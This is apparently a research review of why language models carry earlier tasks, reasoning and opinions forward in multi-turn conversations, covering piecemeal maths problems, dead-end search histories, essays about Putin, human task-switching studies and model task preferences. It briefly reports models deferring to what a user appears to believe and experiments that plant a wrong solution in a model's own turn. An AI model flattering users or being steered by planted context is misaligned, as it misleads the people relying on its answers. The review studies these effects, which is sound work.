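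Even a perfectly scored filler test would not rule out most of the explanations, because several of them predict the same result. Filler removes the strings that the model could copy, so lexical recency predicts that the errors will disappear. But filler also removes the earlier work that the model might be staying consistent with. And because half of the transcript is now irrelevant passages, it no longer resembles a text devoted to one activity.

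The explanation that the model infers what the user wants fits these results slightly less well, because the user's earlier requests were all still there. If GPT-5.2 had been inferring from those requests alone that the user wanted more of the same, some of the intent overrides should have remained. But the filler may have changed what the model could infer from the requests. A user whose last three questions were answered with encyclopedia passages probably wants a proper answer to the current one. In one reply, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier answers, calling them "unrelated garbage text". Huang and colleagues take this as a hint that the model treats such replies as its own work and gives them special weight. The apology does suggest that GPT-5.2 accepted the replies as its own, but it also rejected them, so this is weak evidence that the model tends to stay consistent with its earlier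 replies.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) describes a more careful way to test the content of earlier replies. The researchers identified 111 passages in the assistant's replies across 30 conversations. For each passage, they regenerated the final reply repeatedly with the passage in place and with only that passage removed, then compared accuracy. The runs with the passage in place provide the control that the filler test lacks, and removing one passage hardly changes the conversation's length.

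Removing a passage raised accuracy by only 2 points on average. But for 16 passages, removal changed accuracy by at least 25 points up or down, when chance alone would produce about nine such changes. To check the method, the researchers inserted a false statement, and removing it raised accuracy by 37 points. So a few particular passages seem to have large effects, which is good evidence against length as the whole explanation. The user in these conversations was supplying one problem piece by piece, so the test concerns wrong answers within a task rather than a return to an old one.

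### Problems that arrive in pieces

That way of building conversations comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into series of short messages. In one of the original maths problems, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it will take before he has 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers over several messages, mentioning the melting in the last. A model that has worked out 3 hours from the earlier messages must then change its answer to 5.

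Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including code, database queries and mathematics, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 90% when the model received the whole instruction at once and 65% when it received it in pieces. (The abstract puts the average drop at 39%, which must be averaged differently, since a fall from 90% to 65% is a relative loss of 28%.) Most of the loss came from unreliability. A model's best attempts were only a little worse, but the gap between its best and worst attempts was much wider.

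The paper identifies several behaviors that contribute to this: models write too much, offer a final solution too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their earlier attempts. This reliance on earlier attempts is a form of carryover, but it isn't quite task repetition, because the task never changes and the model should continue with it. The model's mistake is to keep an assumption or a result that a new message has made obsolete.

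When Huang and colleagues ran four models on 103 of these maths problems, removing the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. These problems suit the experiment unusually well because the user's messages are designed to add up to the complete problem, so the model doesn't need its earlier replies. Each problem also has a definite answer, so the doubts about the judge don't apply. However, the extra instruction that came with the placeholders could still be a cause of the improvement.

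The worked cases show two different ways an earlier reply can mislead. One is by introducing an invented number that later replies rely on. In a problem where John cuts planks from an 80-foot tree, Qwen3-4B assumed that the tree was a cylinder 10 inches in diameter, which the problem didn't mention, and calculated its volume. Each later reply built on the previous result, and the final answer was \$97.80 instead of \$96.

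In the other problem, about tea at a party, 10 quarts were left and four students had drunk 1.5 quarts each. GPT-5.2 correctly calculated that the party had started with 16 quarts, or 4 gallons. The next message added 16 students who each drank 2 quarts. GPT-5.2 repeated the calculation with the new numbers, $16 \times 2 + 10 = 42$ quarts, and left out the 6 quarts from the first group. Without its earlier replies, it included both groups and reached the correct total of 48 quarts.

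Lexical recency does not easily explain the result of the tea problem, because the model repeated a procedure but dropped a number it had just written. One plausible explanation is a mistaken inference about what the user wanted. The model's complete answer may have made the first problem look finished, so that it treated the next message as a correction or a new problem of the same kind. Discourse continuation and learning from a worked example would also explain the repetition.

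Summaries are a further test because they change the wording of the history but keep its substance. In the study of agentic context management, a model faithfully condensed the conversation at each turn, in database problems that arrived in pieces. Accuracy was 56.1% with the full history and between 47.7% and 53.3% with condensed ones, depending on the version. The condensed histories kept the mistaken assumptions and, it seems, most of the harm. If the harm had come from the exact words, rewording them should have helped. Summaries can also lose information that the model needs, which may have hidden a real benefit, but the result doesn't favour lexical recency. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries may have worked better because they discarded nearly everything, including the mistakes.

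The same study shows how much the choice of cases can inflate the benefit of removing replies. On code problems that GPT-5-mini had mostly failed with the full history, removing its replies raised accuracy from 15.8% to 73.7%. The researchers note that selecting failures exaggerates such gains, so they also tested a complete set of 107 database problems with a different model, GPT-5.4-mini. Accuracy rose from 56.1% to 69.2%. The models and tasks differ, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the 13-point gain is probably closer to what a user would notice.

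In simulated customer service calls, removing the agent's earlier turns reduced every model's score to zero. Those turns contained the only record of the agent's diagnostic tool results. An experimenter who removes an agent's earlier replies therefore has to keep the tool results, or the agent will repeat its actions because it lacks information.

An accidental finding from this study bears on local consistency. The researchers used a second copy of the model to extract the user's requirements and gave them to the assistant as a reminder. When this copy read only the user's messages, the assistant's accuracy on the maths problems was 80%. When it also read the assistant's replies, accuracy fell to 40%, below the 60% achieved with no reminder. Accuracy fell similarly on code and database problems, though all the figures come from single runs. The second copy was reviewing the replies and had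 given no answers of its own, so mistaken replies can apparently mislead a model even without a tendency to stay consistent with its own answers.

### Whether models keep good and bad reasoning alike

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* makes a stronger claim about the same kind of conversation, that models hold on to their earlier reasoning whether or not it is sound. If so, they can't be using their earlier replies sensibly as evidence, since sound reasoning should persuade them more than unsound reasoning.

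The researchers sorted conversations by whether the final answer was right or wrong, then had GPT-4o rate how closely that answer resembled the previous reply in its logic and steps. Strong resemblance was the most common rating in both groups, and the two distributions of ratings looked almost the same.

But sorting conversations by the final answer doesn't sort them by the quality of the earlier reasoning. A conversation counts as a good history if the model corrected a wrong previous reply, and as a bad one if the model made an arithmetic slip after a sound reply. The study would need to group conversations by whether the previous reply was right. It would also need to compare the model's answers with those it gives without seeing its previous reply, since two attempts at one problem tend to be similar anyway.

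The study also reports that earlier replies caused more than 70% to 90% of the wrong final answers. This figure comes from GPT-4o's classification of each failed conversation, not from an experiment that removed the replies. The researchers sensibly kept only problems that the model usually solved when given all the information at once. However, two of the three labels GPT-4o could choose from attributed the error to the history, and one of those covered earlier replies that were correct but "misleading".

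Some of the paper's other results fit poorly with the idea that models ignore corrections. It also reports tests on problems that the user first states in full, with some wrong values, and then corrects one value at a time. All four models were more accurate on these than on problems that arrived in pieces. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, solved 58.5% of the corrected maths problems and 47.0% of the piecemeal ones. A first solution based on wrong values can still use the right method, so a model that keeps the method and changes the numbers will do well. Adhering to earlier reasoning helps here, as it does for an agent whose next step resembles the last.

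The paper's remedy is to train models to answer as they would have answered without the intermediate replies. Let $m$ be the final reply and $i^{\text{full}}$ the whole problem in a single message. Besides a reward for a correct answer, the model receives

$$R_s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|m|} \pi_{\text{ref}}(m_t \mid i^{\text{full}}, m_{<t})\right)^{1/|m|},$$

which is the average probability per token (a geometric mean) that the original model would have given to this reply after reading only the complete problem. A reply that makes sense only in the light of earlier mistakes scores low.

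With this training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on piecemeal maths problems rose from 63.8% to 85.7%. Rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 80.3%, so the extra reward accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. Training on maths also raised Qwen3-4B's score on piecemeal coding problems from 37.0% to 55.2%. Reliance on earlier replies therefore seems to be partly a general habit that training can weaken without shortening the conversation history. The gains don't show what the habit is, because a model could improve by copying less, inferring the user's intentions better or giving less weight to consistency.

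### How often people continue a task

If models infer what the user wants, how well they do so depends partly on how often people continue with the same task. This rate matters most when a message is ambiguous. One WildChat user asked for a description of an unmade Christopher Nolan film, then for an outline of an unmade Wes Anderson film, and then sent only another person's name. The natural reply is another unmade film, but the message would be almost meaningless without the earlier conversation.

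A clear request should outweigh even a strong expectation that the user wants more of the same. Suppose, for illustration, that users continue their task 80% of the time, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Suppose also that "Reflect on your response" is 20 times as likely from someone who wants an assessment as from someone who wants another tutorial. The odds that the user wants another tutorial then fall to $4/20 = 0.2$, a probability of about 17%. Assuming that users want to continue can therefore justify a wrong guess about the bare name, but the second Python tutorial is hard to justify that way.

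Existing studies of chat logs don't directly report how often users continue the previous task. Huang and colleagues classified 36.4% of user messages after the first as self-contained, 30.5% as concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% as other references to the conversation. These categories don't record whether the task changed, so the last two can't be added to give a continuation rate of about 64%. The request for a Wes Anderson film makes sense on its own but repeats the previous task, and "Reflect on your response" depends entirely on the earlier reply but asks for a different task. The sample also left out conversations with fewer than five turns.

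Other sources confirm that people switch tasks. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, observes that users often change topic within a conversation. One user asked whether it's wrong to feel depressed, then requested code for a web application. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) describes users who interrupt tasks, resume them and chat in between. Neither paper gives a rate for this behavior.

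A rate from WildChat might not apply to other chatbots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the logs of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. At the end of the study period, people were looking up simple facts in 49.2% of Copilot conversations and 16.6% of WildChat conversations, and generating text in 11.6% and 55.3%, respectively. Someone drafting an essay probably stays with one task for longer than someone checking a fact, so WildChat may overstate how often people continue the same task. Hicke and Tomlinson assigned a single purpose to each conversation, so their data can't show whether people changed tasks partway through.

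They also found that individual users change their habits very little over time, but a user with stable habits may still bring different tasks. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) separated the wording of requests from their content in the opening messages of about 140,000 WildChat sessions. Users settled on a small set of phrasings within a few sessions and applied them to a much more varied range of tasks. For an assistant that remembers earlier sessions, a familiar phrasing would therefore be a better sign of who is writing than of what they want done.

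## Experiments on who did the earlier work

If a model repeats a task to stay consistent with its own behavior, it should repeat the task less when the same earlier work is attributed to someone else. The other three explanations don't predict this. An experimenter can test it by changing only the name attached to the earlier work. The transcript still stays with one activity, and the recent words and the user's requests are the same, so any difference in carryover would have to come from the change of author. Removing the model's replies or replacing them with filler changes several of these things at once.

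If carryover is the same no matter who did the earlier work, that counts against only the stronger form of local consistency. The weaker form, in which a model treats its own choices like an expert's, predicts equal carryover from anyone's work. The stronger form requires models to have learned that a speaker's turns tend to resemble that speaker's earlier ones. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) offers some evidence that they have. Models took over one speaker's part in existing conversations. The human speakers' style matched their own earlier turns better than their partner's, and on most measures the models' replies followed the same pattern. This evidence is about style, however, and the researchers leave open whether models keep the roles apart when they aren't imitating a particular person.

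Changing only the author of a text is also difficult. Moving the text from the assistant's turn to the user's may change its position, and a new name may change how far the model trusts it, so a careless test of authorship could easily measure position or prestige instead. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, measured both effects by giving Qwen3.5-27B exam questions along with a note recommending a wrong answer. When the note included a false argument, placing it before the question instead of after the options raised the error rate by 27 points. Crediting the note to a professor or the session organiser instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 10 points when the note had no argument and about 25 when it had one.

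### Dead ends inherited from another assistant

Xiao and Yu gave search agents a record of ten fruitless searches and measured whether they then tried another route. Each question was set in a fictional world of 19 to 29 short documents. One question asked which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. A chain of four documents led from the Trials, through a visiting delegation, to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another chain led from the organising committee to Meridian Analytics, a company unrelated to the answer.

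The dead-end history followed this second chain, and the documents in the neutral history belonged to neither chain. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own to search for and open documents. Xiao and Yu counted a switch of strategy if at least one of the agent's searches returned mostly documents from the productive chain.

Qwen3-Next switched in 100% of trials without a history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Having any history accounted for 13 percentage points of the 76.5-point drop, and the history being a dead end accounted for the other 63.5. Two fruitless searches were enough to cause a large drop. The dead end had a much smaller effect on the other models. Seven switched 3.6 to 17.4 points less often after the dead end than after the neutral history, and MiniMax M2.5 always switched.

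These results show that a history's content matters beyond its length, but they don't show why. The search tool matches keywords, so an agent that reuses words from the history will tend to get dead-end documents back, as lexical recency predicts. An agent that answered without searching again also counted as not switching.

Xiao and Yu tested authorship in a separate comparison. They listed the dead-end steps in a text before the question and introduced them either as "the work you have done so far" or as the notes of "a previous assistant". Local consistency predicts more switching after someone else's work, which would appear as a positive number in the last column of the table.

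| Model | Switched after the dead-end history | Switching after someone else's work minus switching after its own, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4% | +2.0 (−0.4 to +5.2) |
| Fable 5 | not tested | +1.0 (−1.7 to +4.0) |
| Sonnet 5 | 92.0% | 0.0 (−1.9 to +1.9) |
| Opus 5 | 85.0% | 0.0 (−1.9 to +1.9) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 0.0 (−1.9 to +1.9) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | −0.5 (−2.8 to +1.4) |
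| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | −0.5 (−2.8 to +1.4) |
| Haiku 4.5 | 93.3% | −1.5 (−4.3 to +0.6) |
| GLM-5 | 82.6% | −3.0 (−6.9 to +0.4) |
| Qwen3-Next | 23.5% | −8.0 (−15.6 to −0.3) |

Qwen3-Next switched less after work credited to someone else, the reverse of what local consistency predicts. The evidence for this reversal is weak, since the interval barely excludes zero and a paired significance test gave p = 0.056 even before correction for testing ten models. If authorship had no effect on any of the models, at least one of ten independent intervals would still exclude zero about 40% of the time. Xiao and Yu therefore report no detected effect of authorship in any model. If the reversal is real, it might be because notes from a colleague look like guidance.

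For eight of the ten models, the data rule out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction. But some of these models may have switched in every trial under both conditions, in which case the test could not have detected a difference in how strongly the two versions affected them. The three differences of exactly zero have the same interval that Xiao and Yu report when a model did this. Opus 5 switched in only 85% of trials when the dead end appeared as tool calls in its own turns, so the plain list probably had a weaker effect on it than the tool calls did. Both versions of the list also came from outside the assistant's turns, so a model that reads "the work you have done so far" may not treat the list as its own work.

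In an exploratory version, the agent did the earlier work itself. Nothing was prefilled, and the search tool steered the agent's first five searches towards the dead end. Qwen3-Next went on to a normal search in only 25 of 200 trials, and it switched in 24 of those. Opus 5 nearly always reached a normal search and switched in 85% of those trials. These agents could evidently abandon their own dead ends, but the rates are hard to compare with those for prefilled histories because some trials ended early.

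### Essays for and against Vladimir Putin

The best-known support for local consistency comes from a study of opinions, *Kernels of Selfhood* (Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues, 2025). In human experiments, people who agree to argue for a position they don't hold often move towards it afterwards, especially if they feel they had a choice. Theories of *cognitive dissonance* attribute this to the discomfort of acting against one's own views. The study tested whether GPT-4o shows the same pattern.

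GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution in statistics. It then rated Putin on four seven-point scales, including ones for his leadership and his effect on Russia. Before the ratings, the researchers told it that this task was unrelated and asked it to give its true perceptions and not base its answers on the essay.

In the second of two studies, with 900 conversations, they also varied the choice. Some prompts simply demanded a positive or a negative essay. Others told GPT-4o that it could choose freely, but that one kind would be more useful because the researchers already had plenty of the other. The preprint gives these average ratings, in standard deviations:

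| Essay | No choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 | 1.241 |
| Control | −0.100 | 0.005 |
| Against Putin | −0.913 | −1.081 |

The gap between the positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations without a choice and 2.32 with one. So about three quarters of the larger gap was present when GPT-4o was following an order. In people, an order usually produces little change. Lehr and colleagues accept that the gap without a choice may be a "context window effect", meaning that positive text leads to more positive text, but they argue that this can't explain why choice matters.

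The researchers also considered whether GPT-4o wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then persuaded by them. Claude 3.5 rated the essays for quality and how positive they were about Putin. Adjusting for these ratings hardly reduced the effect of choice. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* reports that the result also held for essays about Xi Jinping and Abdel Fattah El-Sisi.

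Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, object that the essay, whoever wrote it, is still in the model's input when the model rates Putin. They repeated the first study three times, with GPT-4o either writing the essay or receiving it in the user's message. The ratings moved in the essay's direction in every condition, in the chat interface, through the programming interface, and when a single message contained the whole exchange with the essay tagged as the model's or the user's.

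This is good evidence that an essay can influence a model that didn't write it. But local consistency predicts a larger shift after the model's own essay, so the test depends on whether the two shifts were the same size, and finding a shift in every condition doesn't show that. Cummins and colleagues also repeated the study without the comparison between choice and command, so their experiments don't explain the effect of choice.

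Their more general answer to it is that small changes in a prompt often have surprising effects on a model, and none of these effects require anything like a self. They also point out that everything in a language model happens through its context window, so a "context window effect" isn't a rival explanation. This is right, but it also weakens their objection, because if every effect of the history works through the context, the essay's presence there can't show which of its features matter.

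In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) reject the charge that they treated GPT-4o as a person. They say they originally claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. They also say that new data invalidate the critics' evidence.

If the model infers the views of whoever writes the replies, that could explain the effect of choice without assuming that the model feels discomfort or has a self. A freely chosen essay is better evidence of its writer's views than an essay written to order. Suppose, for illustration, that the writer is equally likely to be a supporter or an opponent of Putin, and that supporters would choose the positive essay 80% of the time and opponents 40%. A freely chosen positive essay then raises the probability that the writer is a supporter from 0.5 to $0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) \approx 0.67$. If both would obey an order to write the positive essay,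 the probability stays at 0.5. A model that predicts the writer's next remark should therefore shift more after a free choice.

This is still the form of local consistency in which the hidden thing is the writer's character. Another writer's free choice is evidence about that writer, so it should change the model's own ratings much less. Testing this would require varying both authorship and choice in the same experiment. Lehr and colleagues varied only the choice, and Cummins and colleagues varied only the author.

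The user had asked GPT-4o to disregard the essay, so the model's inference about what the user wanted is a weaker explanation of the shift. However, neither study involved a model repeating a task. GPT-4o moved on to the ratings as requested but carried over an opinion, which is closer to keeping the same manner than to continuing the same task. Whether a model would also persist with a goal it had chosen is a separate question.

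The shift may not appear in every set-up either. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) ran three classic attitude-change experiments with simulated people controlled by language models. Some of the simulated people followed a psychological theory of attitude change. The simplest version, presumably without such a theory, showed no change in any condition.

### One word in the model's own turn

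Essays contain arguments, which could persuade a reader whoever wrote them. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, reduced the earlier work to a single word. The study asked 22 open models pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and then "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong wrote "Yes" or "No" into the model's turn after the first question and measured the effect on the second answer,

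$$\kappa = \ell(\text{after Yes}) - \ell(\text{after No}),$$

where $\ell$ is the log-odds that the model answers yes to the second question. If that answer has a probability of 0.6 after "Yes" and 0.4 after "No", then $\kappa$ is about 0.81. The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so differences in length, topic or layout can't produce the effect.

The prefilled answers influenced the later ones, but the direction depended on the pair of questions. So the models were not just repeating the last "Yes" or "No", which would always have pushed the second answer toward the first.

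However, in the main version, Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. People's answers to related questions are correlated, so even an ideal predictor would use a respondent's first answer to predict the second. Armstrong also tried a prompt with an ordinary assistant, where this reason for consistency is weaker. The comparison varies the answer but not its author, so it shows that a model's apparent earlier answers affect its later ones, but not that they have more effect than anyone else's would. An experimenter could test whether the author matters by telling the model that a new respondent is answering the second question.

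### The same solution under two names

Ni's study also tests authorship more directly. Qwen3.5-27B first solved exam questions in a separate run. Ni then showed it each question again with its own solution, either as its previous turn or quoted as "another participant's worked solution", followed by the wrong advice. The test used 100 questions that the model got right only some of the time, because its answers to these were easier to change.

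When the model could not see an earlier solution, it gave up 27.6% of its correct answers after advice that only stated a wrong answer, and 40.2% after advice that also gave a false argument. It lost 5.2% with no advice, because its answers vary slightly between runs. Showing the earlier solution as the model's own turn reduced the effect of the advice by 22.3 points for the statement alone and 16.3 points for the statement with an argument. Quoting the solution as someone else's reduced the effect by 22.2 and 15.8 points.

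The protection therefore seems to come mostly from the solution itself. However, Ni's data are consistent with a difference of up to about five points between the two versions. The format also differed, since the model's own solution appeared in a three-message conversation and the quoted one was part of a single message.

The wording may have made the two versions more alike than intended. Both ended by asking the model whether it wanted to keep or change "your answer". In the quoted version, the model hadn't given an answer in that conversation, so it may have taken this to mean the other participant's answer. Asking which option was correct would have avoided this.

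Models also tend to keep a previous solution when it is wrong. When told the right answer without a supporting argument, the model corrected 80.2% of its initially wrong answers if no earlier solution was in view, but only 23.3% if its own faulty reasoning appeared as its previous turn. Part of this difference arises because the model was also less likely to correct itself without advice with that reasoning in view, but most of it remains after allowing for that. An argument for the right answer raised the correction rate to 71.4%, even with the faulty reasoning in view.

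### A planted mistake

In those cases the model had produced the solution itself, so it may have been more likely to reach the same answer again. Attributing to the model a solution it never wrote avoids this problem. A false attribution should work as well as a true one, since the text is the model's only evidence of who wrote the solution.

Ni had another model, Gemma 3 27B, write an argument for a wrong answer in Qwen's voice, and placed it in Qwen's previous turn. This planted solution increased errors even when no advice followed it. Ni also cites an earlier study by Haonan Huang, in which a planted wrong derivation made the model less likely to accept a valid correction. Both planted solutions appeared as the model's own work, so the harm could come from their content or from their apparent author.

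Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, call a similar problem "self-anchored drift". They gave problems to Qwen3-8B in pieces, then replaced each of its earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length. This brought its predictions closer to those it made when given the whole problem in one message. But the replacement removed the mistaken content and left the assistant's name in place, so the result shows that the content matters and doesn't support the term's suggestion that it also matters whether the model wrote the replies itself.

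The missing comparison is to plant the same wrong solution once in the assistant's turn and once in the user's. None of Ni's seven conditions does this, and no published study seems to have done it either. The comparison could mislead, because models tend to go along with what a user appears to believe. Both versions might cause equally many errors even if models were trying to stay consistent with their own earlier work, because deferring to the user could cause just as many. The user should therefore present the solution as a third person's and say that they don't know whether it is right.

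## Experiments that let the model choose

The experiments described so far gave the model a request and looked for signs of earlier work in its answer. To study re-choosing, experimenters have to let the model pick its next task. Psychologists have studied such choices in people for over twenty years, and their experiments show that other causes can easily be mistaken for carryover.

### People who choose between two tasks

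Arrington and Logan (2004), in *The Cost of a Voluntary Task Switch*, showed people one digit at a time. For each digit, people chose whether to judge it as odd or even, or as above or below 5. They used a different hand for each task, so the key they pressed showed which task they had chosen. Arrington and Logan asked them to do each task about half the time and in random order, as if flipping a coin to choose each task. The next digit appeared either 0.1 or 1 second after each response.

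People choosing between two tasks at random would repeat the last one half the time. The 12 people in the analysis repeated it 67.8% of the time with the short interval and 59.5% with the long one. The real tendency may be stronger, because the researchers had left out three people who switched too rarely for the other analyses.

A standing preference for one task can't explain this result. Nobody did either task more than 57% of the time, and someone who picked tasks independently at that rate would repeat only $0.57^2 + 0.43^2 \approx 51\%$ of the time. A poor understanding of randomness doesn't explain it either, because people who make up random sequences usually alternate too much. Half the participants later wrote out imaginary coin tosses, and only 37% of their tosses repeated the one before.

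*The Role of Effector-Specific Task Representations in Voluntary Task Switching* calls people's bias toward repeating a task the most typical finding of voluntary task-switching experiments. In *Does temporal predictability of tasks influence task choice?*, for instance, people switched tasks in only 29.7% of their free choices.

One exception is *Effort in Multitasking*, in which people who chose among four tasks repeated the last one 31.6% of the time, not reliably above the 25% expected by chance. But while all four tasks were still available, they moved to the task most similar to the last one 30.0% of the time, which was reliably above chance. Some carryover may therefore lead to a similar task, which a count of exact repeats would miss.

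### Why people repeat

One proposed cause is that people repeat tasks to avoid the delay that comes with switching. Arrington and Logan's participants took 310 milliseconds longer to respond when they switched than when they repeated with the short interval, and 94 milliseconds longer with the long one. In line with this idea, *Scaling of the Parameters for Cost Balancing in Self-Organized Task Switching* cites studies in which people switched more often when switching earned a reward.

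Another proposed cause is *task-set inertia*, an idea that Arrington and Logan credit to Allport, Styles and Hsieh (1994). A task set is the mental preparation for a task, such as knowing which feature of the digit matters and which key goes with which answer. According to this idea, the old task set stays active after the task ends and interferes with the next task.

Task-set inertia originally explained slow task switches, but it can also help explain task choices. *Task-order control in dual-tasks* describes a theory in which people mix two strategies: picking the task that is most active in the mind, which is usually the last one, and producing a sequence that looks random, which for most people means alternating. Repeats outnumber switches when the first strategy has more influence.

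Both causes would lead to fewer repeats after a longer interval, because switching is easier and the old task set has had time to fade. The drop from 67.8% to 59.5% is therefore not evidence for one over the other.

Neither cause applies directly to a language model. A pause between messages changes nothing, because the old task is still in the model's input word for word. The nearest equivalent of the interval is lag, the amount of other material in between. A model also doesn't obviously need longer to start a new task than to repeat an old one. Inertia is closest to lexical recency, since in both, recent use makes something more available, but a task set is a way of handling material and can stay active when the words change.

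The human participants knew that the experimenter wanted a random order, and they still repeated tasks too often. A model that repeats its task after a similar instruction may also have understood the request, so repetition alone does not show that it misread what the user wanted.

### Tasks that people chose and tasks they received

Arrington and Logan's participants chose every task themselves. To see whether people also carry on with a task they didn't choose, an experimenter can assign some of the tasks. Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and Leuthold (2024), in *The influence of reward and loss outcomes after free- and forced-tasks*, did this with a letter task (vowel or consonant) and a colour task (mostly red or mostly blue dots). On half of the trials, a letter and a set of dots both appeared, and people chose which task to do. On the other half, only one appeared, and people had to do that task.

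In the first experiment, the 43 people in the analysis switched tasks in 29.4% of the free choices that followed an assigned task and 20.0% of those that followed a chosen one. The computer assigned the two tasks equally often, so people whose choices didn't depend on the last task would have switched half the time after an assigned one, whichever task they preferred. They switched about 20 percentage points less often than that, which shows carryover from tasks they hadn't chosen. In a second experiment with other participants, the switch rates were 27.8% after assigned tasks and 14.3% after chosen ones.

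Mittelstädt and colleagues suggest that people value a task more if they have chosen it, though standing preferences could also explain part of the difference. If the effect is real, it resembles the finding that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin changed more after an essay it had supposedly chosen to write. Local consistency would similarly predict that models return more often to a task they picked than to one they were given.

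Rewards also affected the choices. In the first experiment, correct answers earned points at random. After a task they had chosen, people switched 16.4% of the time if they had just earned points and 23.7% if they hadn't. After an assigned task, the points made almost no difference. Feedback on whether each attempt succeeded, which players get in the alchemy game, can therefore cause repeats on its own.

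### Goals that the player can abandon

Molinaro and colleagues gave their five models a second game, which Holton, Grohn and colleagues had used with people in 2024. The player earns a point for each fishing net filled with a single kind of animal: crab, octopus or fish. In every round, the game offers an amount of each kind, and the player picks one. Picking the same kind as before adds to the net, but switching kinds empties it first. The offers drift from round to round and sometimes jump, so abandoning a half-full net can be worthwhile.

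Suppose a net holds 33 animals and already contains 20 crabs, and the game offers 3 crabs or 9 fish per round. If the offers stayed the same, the player would need five more rounds to fill the net with crabs, but only four to start over and fill it with fish. Switching would be better, even though the player would lose the 20 crabs.

Because the real offers change, the researchers used a model that searches through possible future rounds to calculate $V$, the advantage of abandoning the current goal over continuing. A player's *indifference point* $V^*$ is the advantage at which the player is as likely to abandon the goal as to keep it:

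$$P(\text{abandon} \mid V = V^*) = 0.5.$$

An ideal player has an indifference point of 0 and switches as soon as switching is better. A positive value means the player switches too late, and a negative value means the player switches too early.

| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Picked the best alternative when leaving a poor goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
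| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it abandoned its initial goal in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each, so its indifference point is theoretically infinite. The game shuffled the offers every round, so Claude can't just have been picking the first one listed.

GPT-5 was reliably more persistent than people, while Gemini and Qwen3 did not reliably differ from them. Qwen3 still filled fewer nets, partly because it chose worse alternatives when it switched. Gemini may have resembled people only because it had trained on the human data, which were public. Centaur often gave answers that weren't among the options, so its early switching may be partly noise.

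Persistence of this kind is different from repeating a finished task. A player who leaves a half-full net loses what is in it, and so has a good reason to stay unless the alternative is clearly better, while someone who has finished a summary loses nothing by translating a text next. Unfinished work also leaves a request open, and texts that are partway through an activity usually go on to complete it. Inferred user intent and discourse continuation therefore both predict more persistence with an unfinished task than with a finished one.

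The indifference point doesn't isolate carryover either. The prompt listed both the earlier rounds and the net's current contents. A model that used only the current contents might hold on just as long, because it overvalued the animals it had or was bad at planning ahead. Removing the earlier rounds from the prompt but keeping the contents would show how much the history matters.

Some choices in the game do follow a finished task. Whenever a net is full, the player starts an empty one and can choose any animal without penalty. The published measures don't separate these choices from the others. The choices would also be hard to interpret, because offers usually change slowly and the best animal for the last net is often still the best for the next. Molinaro and colleagues describe Claude as practically fixated on one goal whatever the conditions, which suggests that it also began new nets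 with the same animal. If so, this would be a striking case of re-choosing, although Claude might instead have favoured that animal from the start.

### What models choose without a history

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) measured the standing preferences of 20 models. Each trial gave the model two options, and the model named its choice on the first line of its reply and then began that task. The researchers argue that this reveals more than asking a model what it would like, because the model has to do what it picks.

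In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three of the tasks were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and converting Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For each model and task, the researchers fitted the curve

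$$P(\text{shorter}) = \sigma(a + b \log_2 T),$$

where $T$ is the average length of the shorter version's output in tokens and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. They then averaged the curve over a range of lengths. The *tedium gap* is the average for the tedious tasks minus the average for the creative ones. If a model picked the shorter version 80% of the time for tedious tasks and 50% for creative ones, for example, the gap would be 0.3. Comparing the two kinds of task at matched lengths separates a dislike of tedium from a dislike of long answers.

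Models tended to pick the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models. The correlation between the gap and a general index of capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering, and 0.58 among the nine that didn't reason, though the second correlation was not statistically reliable. The more capable reasoning models also picked longer creative tasks more often.

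Doing 40 conversions is much like doing 20 and then another 20, so a model that prefers the shorter version is, in a sense, turning down a repeat. This is a reason to expect models to repeat tedious work less than creative work. But the model chooses before it has done any conversions, and its alternative to the second 20 is to stop rather than to do something else. Having already done 20 might make it more likely to continue.

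Tedious tasks are useful for studying re-choosing because carryover should make a model more likely to choose them again, while its standing preference should make it less likely to. If a model that avoids conversions chose them more often after doing some, its dislike of tedium could not explain the increase. A model that writes one metaphor after another is harder to interpret, since it might have chosen metaphors anyway.

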